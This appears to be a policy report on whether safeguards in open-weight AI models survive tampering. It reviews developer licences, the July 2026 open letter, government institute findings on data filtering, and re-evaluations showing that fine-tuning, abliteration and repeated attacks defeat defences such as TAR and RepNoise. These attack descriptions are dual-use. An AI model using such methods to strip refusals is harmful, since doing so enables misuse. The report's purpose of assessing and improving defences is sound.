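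Other developers have been less direct. Mistral and Nvidia signed the July 2026 letter in defence of open weights, which concedes that developers cannot control weights after publishing them. Alibaba's report on Qwen3 does not discuss removing safeguards, and Moonshot's report on Kimi K2 describes attacks that use prompts but none that change the weights.

| Developer | Position on users removing safeguards | Licence terms |
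|---|---|---|
| Meta | Framework includes attackers who retrain open weights (April 2026); no mention in the Muse Glimmer card (August 2026) | Muse Glimmer: Apache 2.0, no limits on use (August 2026) |
| Google | Acknowledged in the first Gemma report (2024) and to the Financial Times (May 2026) | Gemma 3: list of prohibited uses (March 2025); Gemma 4: Apache 2.0 (April 2026) |
| Mistral | Acknowledges loss of control, through the letter (July 2026) | Mistral Large 3: Apache 2.0 (December 2025) |
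| Nvidia | Acknowledges loss of control, through the letter (July 2026) | Open Model License: rights end if a user weakens guardrails without a similar replacement (2025) |
| Alibaba | No discussion in the Qwen3 report (May 2025) | Qwen3: Apache 2.0 (April 2025) |
| DeepSeek | Acknowledged in the R1 paper (September 2025) | R1: MIT (January 2025) |
| Moonshot | No discussion in the Kimi K2 report (July 2025) | Kimi K2: MIT with an added duty on very large businesses to display the model's name (July 2025) |

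Of these documents, only Meta's framework makes durability a condition of release. One likely reason the others don't is that nobody could meet a strict version of the condition. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises an October article in *MIT Technology Review*, which cites a recent preprint that found no current approach withstands every tampering attack. A developer could still adopt a weaker condition, such as resistance to an attacker with a stated budget, but it would first have to decide which attacker to consider.

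### What a licence can do

Developers can forbid users from removing safeguards even when they cannot prevent it. The acceptable-use policy for Llama 3.3, from December 2024, prohibited users from circumventing or removing safety measures. Nvidia's 2025 licence is more flexible and lets users replace a guardrail with a similar one that suits their purpose.

Terms like these can influence a company that sells a product under its own name. The developer can find the product, write to the company's lawyers and sue. The company's customers and investors may also insist that it comply. Nvidia's terms also cover reducing a guardrail's effectiveness, so a bank that builds a customer-service system on an Nvidia model has good reason to check that its fine-tuning has not weakened the model's refusals. Licences are therefore best suited to preventing businesses that mean no harm from weakening safeguards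 by accident.

To enforce its licence against an anonymous user, the developer would have to discover the breach, identify the person and find a court with authority over them. The threat of a lawsuit would also add almost nothing to deter someone preparing a chemical attack, who already risks a long prison sentence. The Llama 3.3 policy did not stop the Financial Times' journalists from removing the model's refusals.

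Licences could do more against people who distribute altered models, because distributors need a public place to host them. A developer could ask Hugging Face to take down copies that break its licence, which would inconvenience casual users. But thousands of abliterated models remain easy to find there, and some presumably break their licences, so developers do not seem to be enforcing the terms systematically. Tracing copies can also be difficult. For example, one user posted Meta's model card for Muse Glimmer under the name Optime-30B, without explaining whether the weights differ from Meta's.

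Developers are also dropping use restrictions from their licences. Many leading open-weight models are now released under Apache 2.0 or MIT, which let people use a model for any purpose. Muse Glimmer's card lists any use that its Apache licence prohibits as out of scope, but the licence contains no list of harmful uses. The change makes models more attractive to users. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, the software developer Willison (2026) welcomed the "clean" licence as an improvement on the "janky" ones Meta had used for Llama. The old terms did little against deliberate misuse, so dropping them probably makes little difference to safety, but a developer that chooses Apache 2.0 can no longer point to its licence as a safeguard.

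### The July 2026 letter

In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration considered action against Chinese developers of open models. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, this prompted an open letter that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published on 24 July. The 25 signatories of the launch version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

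The list of signatories grew quickly. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reported 32 by the next day, including OpenAI. By 26 July there were 50, including Google, according to IT之家's *谷歌、AMD、Cloudflare等公司加入，签署支持AI开源模型发展公开信组织增至50家* (2026). The version on Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) page had more than 270 by 3 August. The letter's wording had not changed, so the later signatories added political weight but no new evidence or commitments.

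The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They give two main reasons why openness could still improve safety. First, attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability. Second, outside researchers can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop better safeguards, as programmers do with open-source software. They add that closed models are not inherently safe, since people can steal or misuse them and outsiders may not notice their failures.

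Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after the July break-in supports the argument about defenders. Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models* quotes the company's head of machine learning as saying that Hugging Face contained the attack "very quickly" with the model, after the guardrails of Anthropic's Fable 5 failed to recognise that the company was defending itself. The case shows that defenders sometimes need a model they control, but not whether they gain more from public weights than attackers do.

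The comparison with open-source software is weaker for safeguard removal. Linux users install security fixes because they want a secure computer, but someone who wants a model's help with an attack has no reason to install a version with stronger refusals and can keep using an older copy. Outside scrutiny therefore mostly protects users who want the safeguards to work, though it can also improve later models. Much of the research on tampering has also depended on outside access to model weights. Tamirisa and colleagues, for example, needed Llama 3's weights to build and attack their safeguard.

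The signatories also want protections to respond to "real and demonstrated harms". That approach suits hosted models better than published ones, because nobody can recall a published model after the first incident.

### Amodei's reply

Anthropic did not sign, and on 27 July it published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He thought that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing to prevent misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". Licences accomplish little for the same reason.

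Amodei argued that open-weight models potentially carry more risk than closed ones because it is "very difficult to apply guardrails to them or monitor their usage" and because nobody can withdraw them after release. He called for mandatory pre-release testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed and from any country, for cyber, biological and alignment risks. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. He also called for controls on the sale of advanced chips to China and for action against industrial-scale distillation (training a model on the outputs of a rival's model).

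Amodei disputed the letter's claims about safety. He thought it at least as likely that open weights make safeguards harder to develop and that broad access helps attackers more than defenders. His example was biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a defence takes years even in the best case. The Hugging Face case does not refute this example, since a company can repair its computers within days. But the example is also a prediction about future models, and Amodei wanted tests to settle the question.

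Amodei's proposal would not make tamper resistance a condition either. A model with no dangerous abilities could pass without safeguards, and testing would have to show whether the risks of a more capable one could be reduced. He mentioned "modular training strategies", which Anthropic had worked on with the company AE Studio, as a promising way to make open weights safer. He did not say whether testers should first remove a model's refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, though doing so could change the result.

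Amodei and the signatories both oppose a general ban, accept that developers lose control of published weights, and want targeted rules on distillation. They disagree mainly about what should happen before release. Amodei wants a mandatory test, while the signatories support evaluation in general terms but warn against acting before harm has been demonstrated.

### Who gains

Both positions serve the interests of the companies that hold them. Shepard (2026) notes that open-weight models could increase sales of chips from firms like Nvidia. The commentary *Cui Bono* reports that Palantir had announced a partnership with Nvidia to build custom open-weight models for American government agencies. It also reports that 179 startups had written to the White House two days before the letter because they rely on models cheaper than the leading closed ones. Meta presents its open models as an answer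 to Chinese competitors.

Anthropic sells access to closed models and confidentially filed in June to go public. Critics including David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused it of using safety to protect its business. *Cui Bono* points out that restrictions on chips and distillation would slow Anthropic's competitors. Mandatory testing is less obviously self-serving because it would also apply to Anthropic's own models, though a company that already tests extensively would meet the requirement more easily than a new rival.

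Commercial interest is not a very good predictor of who signed. On launch day, Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, observed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing and would gain most from a crackdown on open models. Two of the three signed within days, even though OpenAI had earlier warned Washington about strong Chinese open models, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports. IT之家 relayed Forbes's suggestion that Amazon was staying away because of its large investment in Anthropic, but Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, lists Amazon among the 235 signatories he counted on 2 August.

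Signing the letter also did not commit any company to publishing its best model, testing an altered copy or keeping safeguards in place after release. OpenAI and Google could therefore support it and continue to sell their most capable models as closed services.

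## What have government institutes found about durable safeguards?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took part in a 2025 study of fairly small models, which found that leaving dangerous material out of training data protects against tampering far better than the defences researchers have added to finished models. This is the main finding on durability from work involving a government institute, and AISI has drawn on it in its advice to developers. Its American counterpart, CAISI, has tested several open-weight models, but its published safeguard tests mostly use prompts and do not show what happens after someone edits the weights.

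### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, researchers from EleutherAI (a research organisation that builds open models), AISI and the University of Oxford removed text about biological threats from a training set and trained models on the rest. Working with real instructions for weapons would have been dangerous, so they instead used specialist biology related to such threats but fairly harmless in itself.

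Their filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen", which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the unwanted subjects. About 92% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking. A small classifier, trained to tell the unwanted material from ordinary biology, then examined the rest and identified which to remove. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. That share should be even smaller for a larger model trained on the same text, because training would take more computation but filtering would not.

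The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on unfiltered data. For the "strong" filter, they skipped the classifier and removed every document that the blocklist caught. These made up more than 8% of the total, and many were harmless. For the "weak" filter, they used the classifier in the last part of training, when developers typically add specialised and higher-quality text. This reduced the share of documents removed in that part from about 9% to 5%.

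Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the standard multiple-choice test of this knowledge, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the test is an unreliable measure of what the models had learned. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models scored at about chance on it.

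The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and 53 academic subjects outside the filtered area. The researchers caution that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests miss.

### How much fine-tuning the models withstood

The main comparison was between filtering and circuit breaking, a defence that developers add after training. Circuit breaking disrupts the model's internal activity when harmful material comes up and is meant to leave everything else unchanged. In earlier tests, it had been the most tamper-resistant method of its kind. Before any tampering, the two methods worked about equally well.

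The team then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the missing biology, over about 10,000 steps. They used the documents that the blocklist came from, so the attack closely targeted what the filter had removed. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the added defences.

They also fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, although nobody had tried to defeat it, while the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats did not improve. A company that adapts a filtered model to its own documents is therefore unlikely to restore the dangerous knowledge by accident.

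Filtering was not the best defence against every attack. When the researchers altered the models' internal signals, filtering gave surprisingly weak protection on the multiple-choice test. It held up when the models could not compare the answer options, so the attack may have improved their guessing without giving them the filtered-out knowledge.

The fine-tuning attack took 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors. Tom's Hardware put the rental price of eight such processors at about $30 an hour, so the attack would cost roughly $130. If the cost grew in proportion to a model's size, the same attack on a model a hundred times larger would cost about $13,000, which a professional team could still afford.

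Data could be a bigger obstacle. The documents came from a project whose datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and the researchers suggest that an attacker might have to find experts and spend tens of thousands of dollars to assemble something comparable. Truly dangerous material would probably be harder to collect than their stand-in. But nobody knows how good the data has to be, and one attacker could share the dataset or the retrained model with others.

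### Knowledge supplied at the time of use

The team tested how well a person could get around filtering by supplying the missing information in a prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper, and asked each question with and without the abstract. Filtered models did well when they had the abstract.

Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented this by disrupting the model's use of text in its prompt. However, no model resisted an attacker who first fine-tuned it and then supplied the abstract. For an open-weight release, the combination therefore helps against people who only write prompts, but much less against people who can retrain the model.

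How serious this is depends on what the attacker finds difficult. The researchers note that someone could look up the information with a search tool instead, which would limit how much the model helps. This argument is more convincing when the answer is in a single abstract, as it was in their test, than when someone has to combine dozens of papers and work out why an experiment failed. The test did not cover help with those harder tasks.

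Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate with prompts. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that precise scientific facts come from a few documents, whereas a model can be abusive, or try to comply with a harmful request, without any precise knowledge. If so, filtering could keep a model from helping with the most technical parts of making a weapon, but would do little to stop it from writing scam messages or encouraging violence.

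The team also tried to go beyond filtering by rewriting the biology documents to contain false information and training models on them, hoping to make the correct facts harder to restore. This brought no clear improvement over filtering, and it often raised the models' scores. The team suspects that even false biology made the models better at guessing the answers.

The study tested small, text-only models that were well behind the best open models of the same size. The models had not been trained to follow instructions or use tools, and the study measured their knowledge only with question-and-answer tests. It provides good evidence that filtering works better than the alternatives, but weak evidence about how long a filtered version of a leading model would resist tampering.

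### AISI's advice to developers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its guidance, *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, on 29 August 2025, the same month as the study. The guidance sorts the available measures into three kinds. The institute's safeguards researchers also rated each technique, but describe their ratings as best guesses.

| Kind of measure | Examples | AISI's view of its limits |
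|---|---|---|
| Model-based | Selecting training data; tamper-resistant fine-tuning; marks in the weights that help trace copies | Filtering at scale is difficult and makes errors; attackers can easily undo current tamper-resistant fine-tuning; tracing fails against some effort |
| External | Content filters; monitoring tools; watermarks on what the model produces | Users can trivially switch off external safeguards, though they help against accidents and unsophisticated misuse |
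| Procedural | Audits with full access; documentation; staged release; customer checks; withdrawing a model; keeping the weights closed | Withdrawal slows the spread of a model but cannot recall copies |

AISI reports that an attacker can undo current methods of tamper-resistant fine-tuning, such as TAR, in minutes with dozens of training examples. It still regards better methods as a major aim for research.

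It picks out two techniques as especially important: selecting training data to reduce the risk of a release, and full-access audits to measure that risk. An auditor with full access can fine-tune the model as an attacker would. AISI calls this kind of worst-case testing "a crucial step for open-weight releases". OpenAI had just done similar testing on its own model, gpt-oss, but an outside auditor would have less interest in seeing the model pass.

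The preference for filtering rests partly on AISI's own study, so it does not independently confirm that filtering works. AISI also cites separate work by Anthropic, which likewise found that filtering reduced harmful abilities while keeping useful ones. Filtering and auditing also complement each other. OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss, where filtering seemed to make little difference, suggests that a developer that has filtered its data still needs an audit to find out whether the filtering worked.

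The guidance comes with an example checklist of questions that a developer could use to summarise how it managed the risks of an open-weight release. The checklist could help outsiders see that a developer had skipped tampering tests, for example, but AISI does not require anyone to complete it.

### Problems that remain unsolved

Stephen Casper and 21 colleagues published the paper on open technical problems in a journal in March 2026. Four of the 22 list AISI as an affiliation: Andrew Strait, Robert Kirk, Geoffrey Irving and Yarin Gal. The others work at universities, companies and non-profits. Casper, the first author, is listed under AISI in *Deep Ignorance* but under MIT in this paper. The paper is therefore a collaboration with institute staff and not a government position.

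It lists 16 problems, and several concern whether filtering will work as well for other models and subjects. Filtering out a whole scientific field seems to work better than filtering out a narrow topic within one. Larger models may learn more from each document, so a few missed papers could matter more to them than to the small models in *Deep Ignorance*. A filter also has to find dangerous content in many languages, and in images and other media. Casper and colleagues also say a model might work out dangerous knowledge from harmless material that any sensible filter would let through.

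A developer may discover such a failure only at the end of a long training run. It might then have to start again, which would be very expensive for a leading model.

Tamper resistance is hard to test because fine-tuning attacks can vary in their data, length, method and how strongly each step changes the weights. A defence that survives one combination can fail against another, and nobody knows which combinations a tester can safely skip. This uncertainty also affects defences added after training. Their inventors often report resistance to thousands of examples, but when other researchers attack the same defences, the best have lasted several hundred steps. Casper and colleagues think it possible that no method applied after training can remove some kinds of knowledge deeply enough.

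Another open problem is how a developer could prove that it filtered its training data. Someone who downloads a model can test its outputs but cannot see the data it was trained on. Cryptographic methods could in principle let a developer prove that it had left certain data out without publishing the rest, but the calculation would take far too much computing power for a model with billions of parameters trained on trillions of tokens. For now, a regulator that wanted to reward filtering would have to inspect the developer's records or rely on attacking the finished model.

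Developers could also release most of a model and keep a few of its layers on their own servers. This would let them watch how people use the model before releasing the rest. Running a model this way is slow because the two parts have to exchange information constantly. Attackers have been able to reconstruct small hidden portions of small models, but it is unclear how much harder this would be with large models.

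### American guidance on public weights

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also known as NIST AI 800-1, is a draft set of voluntary guidelines from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of CAISI. It covers models that people could misuse to threaten public safety, including models with safeguards meant to block the dangerous abilities. The guidelines concern marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what existing technology already poses.

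Several recommendations bear directly on tampering:

- When measuring a model's abilities, the developer should get the best performance it can, including by fine-tuning. If real attackers would have more resources than the testers, it should allow for the difference.
- People testing safeguards should consider every level of access an attacker might have, up to direct access to the weights, and find the lowest level at which the safeguard fails.
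- The developer should have evidence that a safeguard works before relying on it.
- It should leave a margin of safety for what attackers may learn after release, and a larger one where the harm is more severe or less certain.

Together, these would rule out using refusals that had withstood only prompts to justify publishing a dangerous model. Publication gives everyone the level of access at which such refusals begin to fail reliably. But the draft does not state this conclusion or specify how many steps or dollars a safeguard should withstand.

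It also lists possible measures, including filtering data, unlearning, and training that makes safeguards harder to remove through later fine-tuning, but warns that their effectiveness varies widely. It advises developers to consider offering a model through an API before publishing it, because their options are "severely limited" once the weights are widely available.

NIST invited comments on the second draft of its guide until 15 March 2025. The guide was still an active project in August 2025, according to a later update to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024). It would be voluntary even in its final version.

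### What CAISI tests

CAISI has evaluated Chinese open-weight models for performance and, in some cases, for how well their safeguards resist prompts. In September 2025 it published a study of three DeepSeek models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own computers and used publicly known jailbreaks. The DeepSeek models gave detailed harmful answers in 95% to 100% of tests, compared with 5% to 12% for American models.

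CAISI got these scores using prompts alone, although it had the weights and could have changed them. The American models in the study included gpt-oss. OpenAI had already shown in its own tests that further training could remove that model's refusals.

The study also covered agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email. NIST reports that DeepSeek's models were far more susceptible to it than leading American ones. Hijacking harms the model's own user, who doesn't want to remove the protection, so it is right to test the released version's behaviour for this risk.

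CAISI's other results are mainly about model capabilities. It found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, was the most capable Chinese model at the time but behind the leading American ones. In 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 at the developer's recommended settings, and NIST put the Chinese frontier about eight months behind the American one.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) contains the clearest statement about tampering. CAISI writes that it did not test any model version with its built-in safeguards removed, and it describes its results as a lower bound.

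For computer security, the omission probably makes little difference. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, with or without a jailbreak, but it refused none of ten exploit-building tasks, some of which could run to hundreds of exchanges. Its measured hacking ability should therefore be close to that of an altered copy.

The gap matters more in biology. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. The results therefore don't show how much dangerous biological knowledge the model contains or what it would output after abliteration. The draft guidelines from CAISI's predecessor, which are addressed to developers, recommend fine-tuning a model to find this out.

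Timing also limits the use of these tests. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 about three weeks after Z.ai released the weights. The assessment could inform businesses choosing a model, or Z.ai's decision about its next model, but not the decision to release GLM-5.2. CAISI's later assessment of GLM-5.3 and AISI's estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones have the same limitation.

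The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) appears to have shifted its focus away from open-weight models. Since the August 2025 guidance, the titles on its list of safeguards research have mostly concerned jailbreaks of well-defended systems, monitoring of AI systems inside companies, and misbehaviour by models. Some of this work could help with open-weight models, but none of the titles up to late September 2026 is specifically about them.

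### What has changed in release practice

Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation of ten popular open-weight model families from 2025, the most downloaded from each developer. Six of the ten mentioned selecting data for safety, although some did so only for later stages of training, not for the original data. Only OpenAI reported testing a tampered model. None of the documents mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or ways of tracing copies.

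A developer may take precautions without reporting them. Nearly all of these models also came out before AISI's guidance, so the survey provides a baseline but doesn't show whether developers followed the advice.

Some developers have since moved in the direction AISI recommended. Thinking Machines tested versions of Inkling without refusals, Meta committed to training its models in dangerous subjects before publishing weights, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. It is hard to credit the institutes with this, since OpenAI had tested gpt-oss before the guidance appeared and others could have copied it. The change has also been in how developers measure danger, and no developer of a leading open-weight model appears to have shown publicly that its data filtering survives an attack like the one in *Deep Ignorance*.

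Casper and colleagues think private companies have little incentive to develop such safeguards, which are costly to research and will resist only a limited amount of tampering effort. Companies also have to decide to filter before training begins. If a pre-release test shows that a finished model is too dangerous, the company cannot filter the data without training the model again. A company that sells a closed model first and hopes to publish the weights later, as Meta plans to do with Muse Spark, would have to filter the closed model's data too, or pay to train a second model for release.

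## Can a weak defence be worse than none?

A safeguard that attackers can easily remove does harm mainly because people trust it. This false assurance, meaning confidence that the safeguard's strength does not justify, can lead a developer to publish a model it would otherwise have withheld.

Suppose publishing a model's weights brings a benefit of 10, and causes harm of 100 if the model's safeguard fails. The developer reads that the safeguard fails 5% of the time, so it expects harm of 5 and a net benefit of 5, and publishes. If the true failure rate is 90%, the expected harm is 90 and the expected net result is −80. Without any safeguard, the developer would have expected the full harm of 100 and kept the weights closed, for a net result of 0. The weak safeguard therefore makes the expected result 80 worse than having no safeguard.

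The whole loss comes from the changed decision. A developer who knew the true rate would also have withheld the model. If the developer had been determined to publish anyway, even this weak safeguard would have reduced the expected harm from 100 to 90.

With these numbers, publishing is worthwhile only if the failure rate is below 10%. Suppose the developer thinks the rate is either 5%, as claimed, or 90%. It should publish only if it is more than 94% sure of the claim, and that much confidence is hard to justify for a new method that few outsiders have attacked.

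A regulator can make the same mistake by treating a passed test as proof that a safeguard works. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight policy, recommends tying release decisions to concrete, testable criteria, and adds that safeguards have to work in real use as well as in idealised conditions. Real-use performance is harder to put into a rule. A regulator could approve a model because its safeguard survived a fixed list of attacks, although real attackers have no reason to limit themselves to those attacks.

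Companies that build products on a model may also drop their own protections if the developer calls the model's refusals durable. Suppose a company's fine-tuning reduces the share of harmful requests that the model refuses from 95% to 40%. If the company has a filter that stops 80% of the harmful requests the model doesn't refuse, 12 in every 100 get through, compared with 60 if it has removed the filter.

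### What TAR's inventors claimed

The best-documented case of a durability claim that later became more modest is TAR, which trains a safeguard against simulated fine-tuning attacks. Its inventors released their code and first models in August 2024. In the abstract of their preprint, they claimed that attackers could not remove the safeguard even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues, who examined the preprint, describe the claim as resistance to 28 test attacks of up to 5,000 steps.

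On 14 October 2024 the team announced on its code page, *tamper-resistance* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024), that it had found contamination in one of the datasets meant to preserve the model's general abilities. The team corrected the data, trained a replacement model for biology and asked other researchers to use that model in their tests.

In the version published at the ICLR conference in 2025, Tamirisa and colleagues claim resistance to "hundreds of steps of fine-tuning". They describe up to 26 attacks, which run for 500 steps by default. They also acknowledge that protection varied against forms of fine-tuning that use fewer computing resources and against some settings not used in TAR's training.

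A developer planning a release in September 2024 would therefore have relied on a claim roughly ten times as strong as the published one, and on a model that the team was about to replace. The team limited the damage by making the protected models available for outsiders to download and attack.

### Running the tests again

Qi and colleagues, from Princeton and Google, re-evaluated TAR and RepNoise, an earlier method that tries to turn a model's internal response to harmful material into random noise. RepNoise's inventors had reported that their model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues mostly used attacks that the inventors claimed their methods could resist, and they checked with both teams that they had implemented the methods correctly.

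Repeating an attack was sometimes enough to defeat a safeguard. The original RepNoise tests always presented the training examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. In two of the three settings, the most successful run left the protected model about as harmful as the unprotected one. They also repeated three attacks meant to recover a TAR-protected model's knowledge of biological threats. TAR's developers had reported that two of these failed completely and that the third raised the model's score to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, the most successful run exceeded 60% for all three. The unprotected model scored about 70%, and guessing would score 25%.

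The inventors' figures were within the range of the new results, so there is no sign that they misreported anything. But an attacker can try repeatedly and keep the best result. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is 83%.

Attacks also became more reliable when the researchers used standard training software instead of the inventors' own. With minor adjustments to the training settings, an attack on TAR that had sometimes failed worked consistently. The protection seemed to depend on the attacker's training becoming unstable in its first steps, which people who train models often know how to prevent.

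Test scores also depended on how the questions were asked. TAR's first biology model scored about 25% on the standard multiple-choice test, no better than guessing. It scored above 45% when the researchers put the same questions in an ordinary chat format and had people or another AI model read the full answers. The replacement model did not have this weakness, but it became oversensitive to harmless biology questions. Qi and colleagues also found that TAR made the model answer some harmful questions that the original would have refused, so in that narrow respect the defence was worse than none even before anyone relied on it.

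Both methods were supposed to remove harmful information, but fine-tuning on unrelated data restored much of it. For RepNoise, 100 harmless examples were enough to do this.

The TAR team's reporting also made the safeguard look stronger than it was. Of the 28 attacks on the biology model, 20 used the same basic approach and dataset with different settings. Only two used a less resource-intensive kind of fine-tuning that largely defeated TAR. The team had reported this weakness itself, but its main table averaged the results of all the attacks. If 26 attacks left a model's score at 28% and two restored it to 70%, the average would be 31%, which looks close to guessing, even though an attacker could fully recover the lost capability by using either of those two.

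Qi and colleagues advise inventors of a safeguard to state which changes to the model it is meant to resist, and to test it with attacks designed against it. They also recommend repeating attacks with different random choices, using several measures of safety and emphasising the worst result. A developer could base a decision on a claim in this form, such as: "We ran 26 fine-tuning attacks of up to 500 steps, five times each. The highest score was 62%. We did not test abliteration."

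The re-evaluation covered only two methods, on models with seven and eight billion parameters. It doesn't show that a durable safeguard is impossible, and Qi and colleagues credit both teams with early progress. They warn against over-relying on such methods "in their current state".

### More attacks, same pattern

Later tests suggest that TAR and RepNoise were not unusual. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on 21 open-weight models of up to eight billion parameters. Five were versions of Llama 3 with added defences, including TAR, using weights published by each defence's inventors. Every model faced nine kinds of attack, with 40 combinations of settings tried for each. For every model, at least one attack succeeded, producing a harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1.

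*TamperBench* counted an attack only if the model lost at most 10% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. This keeps testers from overstating the danger, because some attacks made a model agree to anything but damaged it so badly that its answers were probably useless. However, *TamperBench* focuses on refusals, so it provides little evidence about data filtering.

Testing only fine-tuning attacks, even across many settings, can also create false assurance. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, presented at the 2026 ICML conference, examined three models: Qwen3.5-9B; a small model whose developers had built safety into its original training; and a small Llama model with a "self-destructive" safeguard, meant to ruin the model if someone fine-tunes it for harm. The attacks involved no training. Some combined malicious instructions with a prewritten opening for the model's answer,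 and others altered the model's internal signals to suppress refusals. Harmful responses rose substantially, including in models with safeguards designed to withstand fine-tuning. The study recommends testing attacks through prompts, internal signals and weights before release.

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) give figures for a similar comparison in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. They trained their own versions of TAR and of SEAM, a self-destructive safeguard, on a Llama model with eight billion parameters, then attacked each model with abliteration. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded before and after the attack.

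| Set of harmful requests | Ordinary refusals only | With SEAM | With TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% or 68% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% or 77% |

SEAM looks like the safest choice on all three sets before the attack, but afterwards it is only slightly better than ordinary refusals on two of them. Someone who saw only the pre-attack figures, or only the results of fine-tuning attacks, would badly overestimate what SEAM adds.

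TAR held up better, but how much better is uncertain because the paper gives two figures for what seems to be the same attack. The higher figure is more plausible for HarmBench. A request counted as successful if any of 96 variants of the attack worked, and 20 variants chosen at random already reached 66%, so the full set should reach at least that rate. TAR also let through 29% of HarmBench requests before any attack, compared with 7% for ordinary refusals. This fits Qi and colleagues' earlier observation that TAR answered questions the original model refused, although TAR did better than ordinary refusals on the other two sets.

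As a remedy, Kuo and colleagues propose including abliteration among the attacks that a model trains against. Doing so reduced the success of their attacks by 10% to 20%, which is useful progress, but only against a weakness the researchers already knew about.

### When an imperfect safeguard still helps

Defenders of imperfect safeguards can accept all of this and still argue that weak safeguards are worth having, because they may deter casual misuse, delay attackers and add to other protections.

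The case for deterrence is fairly strong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards, while highly motivated attackers remain a concern. Commey works out when such safeguards are worth having, by comparing two releases of the same model, one with safeguards that experts can remove and one with minimal restrictions. In the simplest version of the calculation, the safeguards are worth having if:

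δm + ρΔI > βfd + Δb

On the left, m is the harm from opportunistic misuse and δ is the share of it that the safeguards deter. ΔI is the extra one-time loss from publishing without the safeguards, and the discount rate ρ converts it into a yearly amount. On the right, d is the capability that defenders gain from the model, f is the share of that capability they lose because of the safeguards, and β is the harm that each unit of defensive capability prevents. Δb is the loss of other benefits.

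With Commey's baseline values, and β set to 1 for illustration, the left side is about 0.43 and the right side about 0.26. On these values, the safeguards are worth having, and would remain so until the share of misuse they deter fell by almost half, from 62% to about 33%.

However, this calculation assumes that the developer would publish the model anyway. It supports adding a weak safeguard in that case, but it doesn't justify publishing a model that would be unacceptable once capable attackers had removed the safeguard. In the example at the start of this section, deterring casual users would justify release only if it brought the expected harm below 10.

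How useful a safeguard's delay is depends on how long it lasts and who uses the time. Delaying a professional team by a weekend barely helps defenders, but a few months could be enough for some software repairs. The Effective Altruism Forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* puts the cost of the fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* at about $200. Its author knew of no rigorous study of how resistance changes with a model's size.

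Most evaluations check a model only before and after fine-tuning, but *TamperTest*, a testing framework presented at ICLR in 2026, tracks its safety and abilities throughout. This could distinguish a safeguard that fails almost at once from one that lasts most of the test, even if both have failed by the end.

The argument about layers works only if the layers fail independently. Suppose a model has three protections, each with a 20% chance of failing. All three fail together 0.8% of the time if the failures are independent, but 20% of the time if the same attacks defeat all three. Several rounds of refusal training may be closer to the second case, because abliteration could defeat them all at once. Screening orders for synthetic DNA is a more independent layer, because controlling the model gives an attacker no control over the company selling the DNA.

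### Has a release relied on a failed claim?

There appears to be no public case of a developer releasing a leading open-weight model because of a durability claim that later failed. TAR's inventors published protected versions of Llama 3, but anyone could already download the unprotected original. OpenAI and Thinking Machines assumed that users would remove their models' refusals.

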